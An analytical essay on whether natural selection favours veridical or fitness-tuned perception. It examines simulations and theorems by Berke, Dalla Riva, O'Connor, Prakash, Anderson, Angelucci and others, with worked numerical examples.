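Berke and colleagues conclude that people probably perceive the world "in a highly veridical way", because people have so many goals. They allow that a dung beetle, which may have only one use for its ball of dung, could have an interface instead. The simulation shows that when an agent has to lump resources together, having many goals makes it lump those next to each other on the scale. It doesn't show that many goals make perception detailed, because how finely the agent can divide the scale depends on its capacity, which the experiment fixes at two percepts.

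Still, the earlier simulations seemed to count against realism because their maps didn't group neighbouring states together. Berke and colleagues kept the same number of percepts as the soda-can robots had, but changed the tasks and got the opposite result. A shortage of percepts alone therefore can't explain the robots' folded maps.

### Why neighbouring resources must have similar payoffs

As with the sticks, these results depend on neighbours having similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues state this assumption and note that the earlier simulations shared it. They would expect all possible maps to be about equally common, however many tasks there were, if payoffs in every task varied erratically from one resource to the next. Only about 1 per cent of agents would then have an order-preserving map.

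Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues built a small model for a different purpose, but it can be used to check this by hand. The world has four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The three tasks are to report the left digit, the right digit, and whether the two digits differ. Any two states call for the same answer in exactly one task, so all pairs of states are equally similar. Suppose an agent has two percepts and can choose, for each task, which answer to give for each percept. A map that separates one state from the other three lets the agent answer correctly 75 per cent of the time in every task. This holds whether the separated state is at the end of the list, leaving the other three adjacent, or in the middle, splitting them up. Adding tasks gives order-preserving maps no advantage here, because the tasks have no order in common.

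Berke and colleagues defend the assumption by asking why an animal would perceive a physical dimension that had no connection with fitness. This is a good reason to expect some connection, but not necessarily a smooth one with a single peak.

In *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor examines this link between payoffs and similarity more closely, using a signalling game. A sender observes the state of the world and sends one of a few signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has an ideal act, and the closer the receiver's act is to the ideal, the higher both players' payoffs. O'Connor treats the two players as parts of one organism and the signal as its percept.

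The best strategies in this game divide the states into unbroken regions, each containing the states that are closest to one of the receiver's acts. Selection tends to produce such regions too, and exceptions seem to become less likely as the number of states grows. The organism has only one task, so an order-preserving map can evolve without many goals. The frog had to choose the best pool for its eggs and could treat all bad pools alike. But in O'Connor's game, the organism has to respond well to whatever state it finds itself in, and states at opposite ends of the scale need different responses.

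O'Connor warns that similarity enters the game only through the payoffs, which limits the support this gives to realism. If the same acts succeed in two very different states, the model treats both states as the same point. The results therefore show that organisms will group states that require the same action, whether or not those states are otherwise alike.

The same is true of the eleven resources. Their numbers matter to evolution only because the payoff functions change smoothly from one number to the next. If the resources also had some other order in the world, with no effect on payoffs, the agents would evolve to ignore it. The simulation shows that many tasks select for whatever order the tasks share. Realists must also assume that this order exists in the world.

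O'Connor thinks the opposite view, that perceptual categories don't track the world, also needs an extra premise, because it has to assume that payoffs have little to do with the world's structure. O'Connor sees no good reason to assume this. A vervet monkey should respond in much the same way to a leopard 20 feet away as to one 21 feet away, because the two situations are physically so similar. If similar situations usually call for similar actions, perception should usually group similar things together.

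But it need not distinguish between different things. If the same escape route works against leopards and human hunters, a monkey could use one category for both. Similarly, in human colour vision, surfaces that reflect nearly the same mixture of wavelengths look alike, but so do some that reflect quite different mixtures. Grouping different things together can't do well for long in the main experiment, because the peaks fall at random and distant resources are rarely good for the same tasks. But in nature, two very different things might be interchangeable for nearly everything an animal does.

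### More than one dimension

Real objects differ in many ways at once. Berke and colleagues did not simulate this, but they argue that the outcome would depend on how many tasks an agent has relative to its perceptual dimensions. Suppose resources vary along two dimensions, and an agent sees one as red or green and the other as big or small. If it has many more tasks than perceptual dimensions, it can't devote a dimension to one task without doing worse at others, so they expect the same result as before. If it has more perceptual dimensions than tasks, each dimension can specialise in one task, and they expect the result to be an interface.

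On this view, the outcome depends on how many different tasks there are for each perceptual dimension. People have many goals, but they also perceive a great many dimensions, so the case for humans is less simple than a long list of their goals suggests. The argument also assumes that each perceptual dimension corresponds to one physical dimension. A perceptual map could mix physical dimensions, for example by using red for things that are either large and light or small and heavy, and the argument doesn't show that selection would remove such mixtures.

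Specialised percepts may also preserve more order together than separately. The frog might, for example, see one colour for pools that suit its eggs and another for those that don't, and also taste whether a pool is fresh enough for fly larvae. Very fresh and very salty pools would have the same colour but taste different, so colour and taste together would divide the scale into unbroken fresh, middling and salty stretches. Berke and colleagues would count each percept as specialised for its task, yet the pair would pass their test for a veridical map. A pair would fail if the frog's two goals both needed middling water, at slightly different salinities, because neither percept would separate the freshest pools from the saltiest.

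## Which distinctions must a shared perceptual system keep?

Berke and colleagues found that order-preserving maps do best when there are many tasks or the tasks differ greatly, but their simulations can't show exactly which features of the tasks are responsible. Dalla Riva analyzes the same situation mathematically in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint posted on 5 March 2026. He offers his theorems as the detailed models that Hoffman and Singh had called for.

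He answers that a fixed perceptual map should keep two world states apart if their payoffs differ in some task the organism faces. A map that does this for every such pair has *ecological veridicality*. The definition doesn't require the map to preserve order.

### Measuring how much a distinction matters

In the model, capacity is fixed and each world state has its own probability. A task has more weight if it comes up more often or affects fitness more. For a raptor, hunting tasks would have most of the weight.

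The *task distance* between two states w₁ and w₂ is

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²],

where f is the payoff function of a randomly chosen task and E is the average over tasks. In other words, take the difference between the two payoffs in each task, square it, and average the results. Suppose three quarters of a frog's decisions about pools are about eggs and one quarter are about finding larvae. A very fresh pool and a very salty one are both worth 0 for eggs, but the fresh pool is worth 8 for larvae and the salty one 0. The task distance between them is ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 64, or 16. If the frog only laid eggs, it would be zero.

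The organism knows which task it has. When it registers a percept, it estimates the payoff by averaging the payoffs of all the states that could have produced it, weighted by the states' probabilities. The map's *risk* is the average squared error of these estimates, over all states and tasks. Dalla Riva assumes that fitness falls in proportion to risk.

### What a map can merge for free

The main theorem is that a map has zero risk if, and only if, each percept covers only states at distance zero from one another. Informally, if a percept covers only one state, or several states that have the same payoff in every task, the organism's estimate is always exact. But if two of the states have different payoffs in some task, no single estimate can be right for both, so the organism makes errors in that task. Squared errors are never negative, so nothing elsewhere can cancel them.

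States at distance zero from one another form groups called task-equivalence classes. These groups can't overlap, because if one state matches a second in every task and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. Each group needs at least one percept of its own, so zero risk is possible only if capacity is at least as large as the number of groups. If every state is in a group by itself, only a distinction-preserving map can achieve zero risk.

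The theory also gives the price of each merger. When two states share a percept, the pair adds

π(w₁) π(w₂) σ²(w₁, w₂) / π(C)

to the risk, where π is probability and C is the set of all states that share the percept. The total risk is the sum over all merged pairs. Merging is cheap if the states are rare or if their payoffs are nearly always similar.

The nine grades of stick are a simple case. Suppose each stick is suited to one of three purposes and worthless for the other two, and all the sticks suited to a purpose are equally good for it. The sticks then fall into three groups, and the three plain bands are ecologically veridical.

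The theorem shows only that selection favours preserving at least the distinctions the tasks require, although Dalla Riva writes that it favours preserving exactly those. Someone who could tell all nine grades apart would also have zero risk. As Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues point out, removing distinctions from a representation can't improve the best accuracy it allows. Selection would remove the extra distinctions if they reduced fitness, as they do in Mark and colleagues' games, but in this model they don't reduce it below the fixed limit on capacity.

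The theorem is also about how well an organism estimates payoffs, whereas the frog and the simulated foragers choose between things. Suppose an animal finds two kinds of berry, worth 5 and 6 units, and only has to decide whether to eat each one. It should eat both, so it loses nothing by seeing them as the same. But under the theorem, merging them counts as a loss, because the animal's estimate of 5.5 is always slightly wrong. Dalla Riva shows that the basic result doesn't depend on squaring the errors and holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives a forecaster the best score only for stating the true probabilities. A decision to eat or leave a berry is less strict, because many different estimates lead to the same choice.

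The difference matters less if the animal sometimes has to choose between the two berries, because it will then take the worse one half the time. Berke and colleagues' agents faced such choices, because any two resources could be the only ones available.

### Keeping distinctions without keeping order

A world with four equally likely states, ordered from 1 to 4, can show that the theorem doesn't require order. Suppose there are two tasks.

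| World state | Payoff in task A | Payoff in task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Neither task is strange. A rewards middling values, as the frog's egg-laying does, and B rewards low ones.

If A is the only task, states 1 and 4 are equivalent, and so are 2 and 3. Two percepts are enough for zero risk, and the frog's folded scale is the map that achieves it. If the organism faces A and B equally often, no two states have the same payoffs in both tasks, so it needs four percepts for zero risk, but they can be in any order.

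With only two percepts, the organism has to merge something. These are the risks of its options:

| Grouping | Risk in task A | Risk in task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One state alone, the other three together | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The order-preserving cut and the fold are both optimal. If A came up even slightly more often than B, only the fold would be optimal.

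Plotting each state's payoff in A against its payoff in B shows why. The four states form the corners of a square, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 around it. States 1 and 4 are therefore at adjacent corners, with the same task distance (0.5) as states 1 and 2, even though they are at opposite ends of the physical scale.

Graded payoffs can favour preserving order. In a third task with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the order-preserving cut has a risk of 0.25 and the fold 1.25, so adding this task would break the tie in favour of order. The smooth payoff curves in Berke and colleagues' main experiment have a similar effect, because resources that are far apart on the scale usually have a large task distance too.

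### How the number of required distinctions grows

Adding a task can require new distinctions but can't remove old ones, because two states that differ in one task still differ in that task whatever else the organism does. In the four-state world, the number of groups goes from one with no tasks to two with task A and four with tasks A and B. Dalla Riva calls this growth a graded cascade. He suggests that a lineage's perception becomes finer as it enters new niches and takes up new behaviours, until the number of groups exceeds its capacity.

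No general number of tasks forces a shared perceptual system to keep every distinction. A frog could use pools in a thousand ways and still not need to tell salinity 40 from salinity 60, if every payoff depended only on how far the salinity was from 50. But a single task can be enough. Laying eggs would require the frog to distinguish all salinities if the hump in its payoff curve were lopsided, so that no two salinities had exactly the same payoff.

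Dalla Riva proves a version of this second point. If a task's payoffs are unrelated random values from a continuous range, a single task separates all the states with probability 1. He concludes that the number of required distinctions grows gradually only with more structured families of tasks, and he gives Berke and colleagues' payoff curves as an example. However, a smooth curve with a randomly placed peak will almost never give two of the eleven resources exactly the same payoff. By a strict count, one of these tasks nearly always requires telling all eleven apart, and the other 1,999 add no further distinctions.

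So the sizes of the task distances can explain why 2,000 tasks produced different maps than one task did, but the number of required distinctions can't. With one hump-shaped task, resources on opposite sides of the peak often have very similar payoffs, so merging them loses almost no payoff. With many tasks, the payoffs of those resources often differ greatly from each other.

### When there are too few percepts

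If there are more groups than percepts, every map has some risk. Dalla Riva shows that the best map is the one whose mergers cause the least total loss. Finding it is much like k-means clustering, which divides points into a fixed number of clusters so that the points in each are close together. Here, closeness is measured by task distance.

This is the situation in Berke and colleagues' simulation. By Dalla Riva's standard, none of their agents could be veridical with only two percepts, and the even split is just the least harmful way to lose information.

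When capacity is limited, the distinctions a perceptual system keeps also depend on how much each task matters. Dalla Riva expects a raptor to register fine differences in movement but to be poor at telling apart the textures of still objects. He argues that this isn't a distortion, because the raptor's perception is fitted to tasks in which hunting matters most. An interface theorist could say the same bird has an interface for hunting. The two would agree about what the bird can tell apart and disagree mainly about what to call its perception.

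Dalla Riva's simulations give only modest support to the prediction about weights. He divided the world states into two regions and gave the tasks that concerned one region up to 100 times the weight of the others. The favoured region tended to gain percepts, but the effect was small and the error bars mostly overlapped. The evolved maps also had an average risk about 0.032 above the best possible, a large gap given that the risks ranged only from about 0.03 to 0.07. He attributes this gap to small populations and limited time.

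### Does evolution find the best map?

The theorems so far describe which maps are best, regardless of how an organism acquires them. Dalla Riva then models a population in which all agents in a generation face the same random sample of tasks. An agent's fitness is a constant minus its total risk on those tasks. Agents reproduce in proportion to fitness, and mutation sometimes alters the maps their offspring inherit.

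Selection by itself lowers the population's average risk until all its members have equal risk. Mutation can push the average back up. For a very large population, Dalla Riva proves that the mixture of maps settles down to a stable one under three conditions:

- The fitness of a map doesn't depend on which other maps are present. This excludes contests such as two agents wanting the same territory.
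- Mutation can lead from any map to any other within each closed set, meaning a set of maps that mutation never leaves, and doesn't lock the population into a repeating cycle.
- Of the closed sets that the population can reach, one grows faster than all the others.

If mutations are also rare, and that set has a single best map, nearly everyone ends up with it. It may not be the best map overall, because harmful or impossible intermediate steps may block the way to a better one. Evolution is sure to find the overall optimum only if mutation connects all the maps, as it does in Berke and colleagues' simulation, where any colour can switch. Smaller populations follow the same path over any fixed number of generations, but with random fluctuations inversely proportional to the square root of population size.

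Dalla Riva checked the result in a world of four states by calculating the population's final mixture of maps exactly, without random sampling. With enough percepts, at least 93 per cent of the population ended up with ecologically veridical maps. With two percepts and tasks that varied in two independent ways, as A and B do, the population settled on the best of the imperfect maps.

He also calculates how many random tasks would be enough to rule out a map that merges separated states but does well by luck. The number grows as a power of the number of states, not exponentially, but it can still be very large. With eleven equally likely states, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a smallest task distance of 1, his formula gives a little over 200,000 tasks for 95 per cent confidence. He warns that this is a worst case and doesn't predict how many tasks real organisms need.

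### Simulations with eleven percepts

Dalla Riva also simulated populations of 500 agents with eleven states and eleven percepts, so that agents could in principle tell every state apart. He used six families of tasks. In four of them, each state has a list of features, and each task gives those features random weights. In the best-conditioned of these four, the weights vary equally in every direction, so all pairs of states are about equally far apart. In the other three, the weights vary up to 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much in some directions as in others, so some pairs have nearly the same payoff in most tasks. The last two families use beta curves, as Berke and colleagues did.

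| Task family | Task distance of the closest pair | Agents that distinguish all eleven states |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variation | 1.00 | About 63% |
| Up to 10 times | 0.22 | About 17% |
| Beta curves, wide | 0.049 | Near zero |
| Up to 100 times | 0.026 | Near zero |
| Beta curves, narrow | 0.009 | Near zero |
| Up to 1,000 times | 0.003 | Near zero |

A random map would distinguish all eleven states only about once in 7,000 tries, so 63 per cent is a strong effect of selection. The distance between the closest pair predicted the outcome well across the six families. The number of tasks per generation made almost no difference within any family.

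This does not necessarily contradict Berke and colleagues, because "number of tasks" means different things in the two studies. In Berke and colleagues' study, populations with one task kept the same payoff function for all 1,500 generations. Dalla Riva's populations with one task per generation got a new task each time, drawn from the same distribution, so they faced the whole distribution over many generations. Having more tasks in each generation only makes selection less noisy.

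For the same reason, his simulation with two percepts and beta curves doesn't really reproduce theirs, although he presents it as an instance of the same result. The simulated populations ended with an average risk of about 0.08 whether they faced one task per generation or a thousand. He would have had to keep a single payoff function for a whole run to copy the original comparison.

The closest pair matters because mutation keeps producing agents that merge states, and selection removes them only if the merger causes a large enough loss. Dalla Riva estimates that selection can keep a pair apart if its task distance is above about 0.48. Only the first family meets this standard for every pair, yet he elsewhere describes the second family as above the threshold too. The estimate is probably too high because it uses the theorem's lower limit for the loss from a merger. If the eleven states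 are equally likely, merging just one pair causes a loss five and a half times that limit. The threshold would then be about 0.09, which the second family exceeds.

Average risk was a poor guide to how many distinctions the agents kept. It was low in all six families, between about 0.01 and 0.05, and highest in the family with the most veridical agents. In that family, every merger causes a large loss, so the minority of agents with mutated maps raise the average considerably. In the other families, agents can merge the closest pairs with almost no loss.

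The test is strict, because an agent fails it by confusing a single pair of states, even if their payoffs hardly ever differ. Most agents in the last four families fail, but their low risk means that they make nearly all the distinctions that substantially affect their fitness. The figures near zero therefore count against the claim that selection produces fully veridical maps, but much less against the claim that it produces maps good enough for many tasks.

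Adding goals brings finer perception only if the new goals give different payoffs to states that the existing goals hardly separate. If a person who uses sticks for kindling, splints and clubs also takes up fencing and rowing, they still won't need to tell grade 1 from grade 2, but they might if they started making toothpicks.

### Is the fitness-beats-truth theorem the one-task case?

Dalla Riva presents the fitness-beats-truth theorem as the single-task case of his theory. He correctly notes that with only one task, a map that merges all states of equal payoff has zero risk, so nothing selects for keeping those states apart. But he acknowledges that a map that keeps them apart also has zero risk, so the fitness-tuned map has no advantage over the truthful one. If the fitness-tuned map still wins, he attributes that to mutation tending to reach it rather than the other equally fit maps.

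Prakash and colleagues' theorem compares two ways of using a single perceptual map. Truth acts on a best guess about the world, while Fitness-only averages payoffs. Every agent in Dalla Riva's model averages payoffs, so the model can't show Truth losing, whether agents have one task or many.

The two strategies don't differ in the case he compares with the theorem. If all the states behind a percept have the same payoff, the most probable state's payoff equals the average payoff. An organism with one task and a perfectly fitness-tuned map therefore does equally well with either strategy. So does an organism with a distinction-preserving map and no noise in its senses, because each percept has only one possible cause. In Prakash and colleagues' example, Truth loses because each of the two percepts can come from foods of very different value.

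Dalla Riva's theory does reproduce the result of the early evolutionary games with few percepts, in which fitness-tuned maps beat order-preserving ones. With task A alone and two percepts, the fold has zero risk and the order-preserving cut has a risk of 0.25. The fitness-tuned maps won those games for the same reason.

The two theorems are also compatible. Prakash and colleagues extend theirs to changing payoff functions by noting that both strategies face the same function at any moment, so the changes don't affect the comparison between them. An organism can use Fitness-only in every task and still have a map that separates all the states its tasks distinguish, as do many of Dalla Riva's simulated agents.

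### Is the argument circular?

A critic might object that the theory assumes its conclusion, since it predicts that perception will keep the distinctions that matter after assuming a set of tasks in which they matter. Dalla Riva replies that the theorem is conditional: *if* an organism's tasks give two states different payoffs, *then* the best map keeps them apart. Biologists would have to find out whether the payoffs do differ, which depends on the organism and its surroundings. He compares this with Newtonian mechanics, which doesn't specify where the masses are.

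This is a good answer to the charge of faulty logic, but the theory is still hard to test in practice. If biologists inferred an animal's tasks from what it can perceive, the theory would fit every animal. To test it, they would have to measure how different states affect survival and reproduction across all of an animal's activities, then see whether the animal confuses mainly the states with the smallest task distances. So far, Dalla Riva has only simulations. He calls the simulation results "statistical shadows", a phrase he borrows from Massimo Pigliucci and Jonathan Kaplan, because they fit his causal account but don't rule out the alternatives.

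He adds that an organism with more than one goal will almost certainly need some distinctions, because two tasks that rank the states differently must separate at least some of them. That is true, but a single task also separates some states unless all of them are worth the same. It is harder to determine which states a real animal's tasks separate, and by how much.

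## Does it matter when goals or surroundings change?

Berke and colleagues' simulated agents may switch goals dozens of times in their lives, but they know every payoff function from the start. Real animals also encounter payoffs that are new to them, and sometimes to their whole lineage.

How well an animal copes depends partly on how quickly the change comes. If a foraging animal hears a predator, its goal changes within a second, and it can use only the percepts and knowledge it already has. If its usual food disappears for a season, it has time to learn what else is worth eating. If the climate shifts over thousands of generations, the perceptual map itself has time to evolve.

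### When both strategies face the same change

Prakash and colleagues argue that their fitness-beats-truth theorem still holds when goals change, because both strategies face the same payoff function at any moment. In the abstract of their 2017 preprint, they go further and claim that changing fitness functions *increase* the selection pressure against veridical perception. Their argument in the text doesn't show this, though the claim may have some merit. If every change brings an unrelated payoff function, there are more chances for the two strategies to lead to different choices, and Fitness-only has the higher expected payoff whenever they do.

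The abstract of the published version (2021) leaves out the claim about changing functions. It also states the theorem more conditionally, describing what follows if perception involves inferring the state of the objective world.

The preprint's argument is sound if the organism knows the new payoff function as soon as it applies. Prakash and colleagues assume this, since they take the function to be "fixed and known to the organism". Their example of the three foods can show how much the argument depends on this assumption. Call the foods A, B and C.

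| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the food is | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Probability after the first percept | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 |
| Probability after the second percept | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Fitness value in the original example | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Fitness value after a change | 4 | 20 | 3 |

Under the original values, Fitness-only chose the second percept, which was worth an average of 6.6 units, against 5 for the first. If A and B swap values, as in the last row, the first percept is worth (4 + 9 × 20 + 3 × 3)/13, or about 14.8. The second is still worth 6.6, because A and B are equally likely to be behind it.

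An agent that had stored only the old ranking of the two percepts would keep choosing the second and get 6.6 units on average. It couldn't tell from its meals that anything had changed, because the second percept still brings 20 units one time in five, 4 units one time in five and 3 units otherwise. It would have to try the first percept to find out.

An agent that had kept the probabilities of the foods could recompute the averages as soon as it learned the new values, and would switch to the first percept. An agent using Truth would also switch, because B is the most likely cause of the first percept and is now the best food. Truth scores 1.6 units less than a stored ranking under the old values but about 8.2 more under the new ones. If the new values apply more than about 16 per cent of the time, Truth does better overall.

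The agent that recomputes does at least as well as the other two throughout, so the theorem still holds. But "Fitness-only" is a misleading name for this strategy. It can adapt immediately only because it has kept the probability of every food, which is more information about the world than the Truth strategy requires.

An animal with a few familiar goals could store a list of the average payoff of each percept under each goal, and switch lists when its goal changed. This would handle moment-to-moment changes among goals that it or its ancestors had already met, and the animal would never have to represent the foods themselves. The stored lists would not help with a new goal, though, so the animal would have to build another one by trial and error.

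As the number of goals grows, the lists come to contain the same information as the probabilities. In the example, the first percept is worth 5 under the old values and about 14.8 under the new ones. Someone who knew these averages and what each food was worth under each set of values could work out that the three probabilities are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, since no others fit. The animal might have no way to do this calculation, in which case it couldn't use the information.

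These points concern the readout, but a fitness-tuned map can also lose information that no readout can recover. Suppose the frog's eggs come to do best at a salinity of 80 instead of 50. A frog with four equal bands can learn to prefer blue, which covers 75 to 100. But a frog that has folded its scale in equal steps has the same percept for 20 and 80, so about half of the pools it chooses will be far too fresh, however quickly it learns.

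### Too much salt or too little

The frog chooses a pool without changing the water, but an animal that regulates its own body has to change a quantity and needs to know in which direction. The vision scientist Barton Anderson raised this objection in a 2015 commentary on the interface theory. Too little salt and too much are both harmful, but the remedies are opposite. A percept that showed only how harmful the current level was would leave the animal with what Anderson calls "a complete guessing game".

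Interface theorists take this need for balance as support for fitness-tuned percepts, but Anderson draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that because the payoff peaks at intermediate quantities, the percept has to rise steadily with the quantity, and the animal needs a separate preference for the middle of the range. He grants that perception should track payoffs directly if organisms can adapt only through natural selection, as in the evolutionary games, but he thinks this changes once animals can adjust their behaviour within a lifetime.

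Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, answer that the timescale is irrelevant. They know of no theorem showing that learning over a lifetime tracks truth while evolution tracks utility, and no evidence that payoffs shape learning less than they shape evolution. They also cite megapodes, birds that can live independently from the day they hatch. A hatchling uses its inherited perceptual system to keep its body in balance before it has had time to learn anything.

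They are right about the timescale, but this supports Anderson's argument more than theirs. An inborn reflex also has to correct the bird's temperature in the right direction. A hatchling needs shade when it is too hot and warmth when it is too cold, whether or not it has learned this. The megapode shows that evolution can supply percepts good enough for regulation. It doesn't show that those percepts track utility, because the bird could just as well inherit a sense of temperature that runs from cold to hot. Anderson didn't need to concede that perception should track payoffs wherever natural selection works alone.

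Their other reply is that an organism can try an action, register whether its payoff goes up or down, and keep going or turn back accordingly. It would reach the right salt level without perceiving how much salt it had. They compare this to reinforcement learning, in which a program can learn from the rewards of its actions even if it can't observe the state it is in.

This is logically correct, so Anderson's claim that regulation *requires* a percept of the quantity is too strong. But guessing is slower and can be dangerous. Suppose an animal is three units above its best salt level, and each drink lowers the level by one unit while each mouthful of salt raises it by one. If the animal can tell that it has too much salt, it needs three drinks. If it perceives only how far off it is, it starts in the wrong direction half the time, notices that it is getting further off, and turns back. That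 takes five moves, so its average is four instead of three. The extra move matters little if wrong moves are harmless and their effects show quickly. But if the animal can't survive more than three units from its best level, half of its first moves are fatal. And if the salt takes an hour to reach its blood, it may eat a good deal more before it discovers the mistake.

Once the animal has found that drinking helps, it also has to remember this to keep drinking. For this animal, "drinking helps" amounts to "too salty", so its memory holds the distinction that its percept leaves out. Similarly, reinforcement learners that can't observe the state usually do better if they keep a record of past actions and outcomes, from which they can estimate the state.

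Hoffman and colleagues add that the fitness value of a food depends on its amino acids, vitamins, minerals and much else. An animal couldn't track all of these, but it can learn that eggs are good to eat and poison ivy isn't, without knowing that vitamins exist. This limits Anderson's argument to the few quantities an animal can adjust in both directions. Still, an animal has to tell eggs from poison ivy before it can learn what each is worth, and it does so by look or smell, which are not payoffs.

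In the argument from many goals, drinking and eating salt count as two tasks with opposite payoffs. Drinking helps above the best salt level and does harm below it, and eating salt does the reverse. A map that sorted salt levels by which act helps would divide the scale once, at the best level, so it would be both fitness-tuned and order-preserving. Only a map tuned to the value of *being at* a given level would group high levels with low ones. Anderson's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect animals to distinguish too much salt from too little, but two percepts would be enough for that. Other arguments are needed to support an accurate sense of quantity.

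### Sparrows and shrinking worms

Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, consider changes that happen too fast for perception to evolve in response. They imagine sparrows that eat worms and prefer the bigger ones. A mutation makes some worms smaller, and because the sparrows tend to leave these alone, soon most worms are small and each provides less food. A sparrow whose perception is tuned to the old payoffs keeps looking for the number of worms that used to be best and goes hungry, while one that also registers the worms' size moves to a place with more worms or bigger ones.

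In a later article, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, explain why the first sparrow can't simply adjust: it would presumably take generations to retune its visual system to the new payoffs. What helps the other sparrow is information about size, which seemed useless as long as all worms were about equally big. (An exact count of the worms would not have helped, although it would be perfectly accurate as far as it went.)

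They then try to show with equations that the same thing happens even if both kinds of perceiver have the same number of bits of information. Two resources, *x* and *y*, rise and fall at slightly different rates:

x = a cos t and y = b cos εt,

where *t* is time, *a* and *b* set the size of the swings, and ε makes one cycle slower than the other. Their combined value to the organism is

U = x + y − xy/I,

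where *I* is a constant. The last term is there because the resources interact, as fats and carbohydrates might in a diet. The organism with an interface estimates the value correctly at the start, as a + b − ab/I, and keeps that estimate for ever. The realist, which Angelucci and colleagues call a critical realist, registers *x* and *y* as they change but ignores the interaction, so its estimate is always x + y.

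Let *a* and *b* be 1, *I* be 2 and ε be 0.9. At the start, the interface's error is zero and the realist's is 0.5. The realist becomes more accurate about an eighth of the way through the first cycle of *x*. Angelucci and colleagues write that the interface has the larger error at every time after the start, which can't be right, because the errors change smoothly and the interface's error starts out smaller. The interface is also more accurate again whenever both resources are close to their peaks. But over a long period, its average error is 1.5 and the realist's is only about 0.2.

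The comparison isn't fair, though, because the realist gets fresh readings of two resources throughout, while the interface gets one reading at the beginning. It is hard to see how they use the same number of bits. The equations also don't describe the sparrows' problem, in which the *relation* between worms and fitness changes. In the equations, U depends on *x* and *y* in the same way throughout, and only the amounts change. A fitness-tuned percept that registered the current value of U would stay accurate, much as the frog's folded scale still works when the frog moves to a new pool.

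In their 2023 article, Angelucci and colleagues explicitly assume that a constant utility function is inappropriate in a changing environment and that knowing how the features vary is a reasonable starting point for assessing utility. Together, these assumptions come close to presupposing the result. The model is a good argument against never updating an estimate, but few interface theorists would defend that position.

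### How much useless information is worth having?

Angelucci and colleagues' other model drops the condition that both kinds of perceiver have equal information, and asks how much an organism should gather. Its surroundings have *N* features that could change, and the organism keeps track of *K* of them. In each generation, *f* harmful changes occur. The organism is ignorant of any given one with probability 1 − K/N, and ignorance reduces fitness by an average of *h* per change. Information also has a price, *Kc*/(*N* − *K*), where *c* is a constant. The price is low at first but rises steeply as the organism approaches complete knowledge. The total loss of fitness per generation is

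f(1 − K/N)h + Kc/(N − K),

and it is smallest when

K = N(1 − √(c/(fh))).

Suppose there are 100 features and *c* equals *h*. With one harmful change per generation, the organism does best to track none of them. With four changes it should track half, and with twenty-five, 80 per cent. The organism should therefore track more features as changes become more frequent, but it never does best by tracking them all.

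Tracking too many features can be worse than tracking none. With four harmful changes, an organism that tracks no features loses 4*h* per generation, one that tracks 50 loses 3*h*, and one that tracks 90 loses 9.4*h*. In this model, fitness falls by the same amount every generation until the population dies out, so populations that started with a fitness of 120*h* would last 30, 40 and about 13 generations, respectively. No population in the model recovers, because Angelucci and colleagues leave out mutations and beneficial changes, and assume that each generation must gather all its information again.

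The result also depends on the organism being unable to predict *which* features will matter. If the same four features changed every time, the organism could track just those four, with a penalty of about 0.04*h*, and ignore the other 96. Information that seems useless is valuable here because any of it might become useful. This is a better argument for tracking the world than the equations with two resources. It supports keeping more distinctions than current goals require, but it doesn't show how percepts should be arranged, because the model includes only the number of features tracked.

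However, natural selection can't favour information just because it might be useful after some future change. In the model, harmful changes happen in every generation, so the information is immediately worth the energy it takes. If they happened once in a thousand generations, sparrows that used energy to register worm size would have fewer offspring in all the generations between, and few might be left when the worms shrank. In Mark and colleagues' games, even a small penalty for exact knowledge was enough for fitness-tuned agents to win. Rare changes can favour extra information only if it takes very little energy, or if the animal already has another use for it.

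### Evolution under switching goals

A lineage may also adapt by changing its perception quickly when needed. Angelucci and colleagues assume that this takes too long, but simulations of other evolving systems suggest that how quickly a lineage adapts depends on which goals it has faced before.

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved networks under goals that switched repeatedly but had parts in common. For example, a circuit that receives input from a small artificial retina might first have to report whether there are objects on both the left and the right, and later whether there is an object on either side. Both goals require the circuit to check each side for an object, and they differ only in how it combines the two answers.

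When the goal stayed constant, evolution usually produced circuits that were highly efficient but had no clear parts. When goals switched in this way, the circuits became modular, with nearly separate parts for the shared sub-problems. They were less efficient at any single goal than the best specialised circuits, but they could rapidly evolve to meet each new goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that switching goals can also make evolution much faster than under a constant goal. Their model is simple enough to solve with equations and suggests a mechanism for the speed-up.

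This resembles the argument from many goals. The parts that detect objects stay much the same, like a perceptual map, while the step that combines their outputs changes, like a readout. But here each circuit is selected for only one goal, the one set for its generation, and the lineage adapts to a new goal when mutations rewire the later steps. So switching goals can favour general-purpose parts even in organisms that each do only one thing.

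But modular circuits aren't necessarily veridical. They have separate detectors for left and right because the experimenters built that division into every goal. The simulation with eleven resources has the same limitation, since evolution found the order that the tasks shared.

Switching between goals is neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reviews experiments by Clune and colleagues, who evolved neural networks to recognise objects on the two sides of an eight-pixel retina. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments. Modular networks evolved once they also selected for fewer connections. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, which simulates hosts and parasites, the targets alternated but modularity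 didn't increase under any settings tried, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. Lineages can evidently keep up with some changes without evolving separate, reusable parts.

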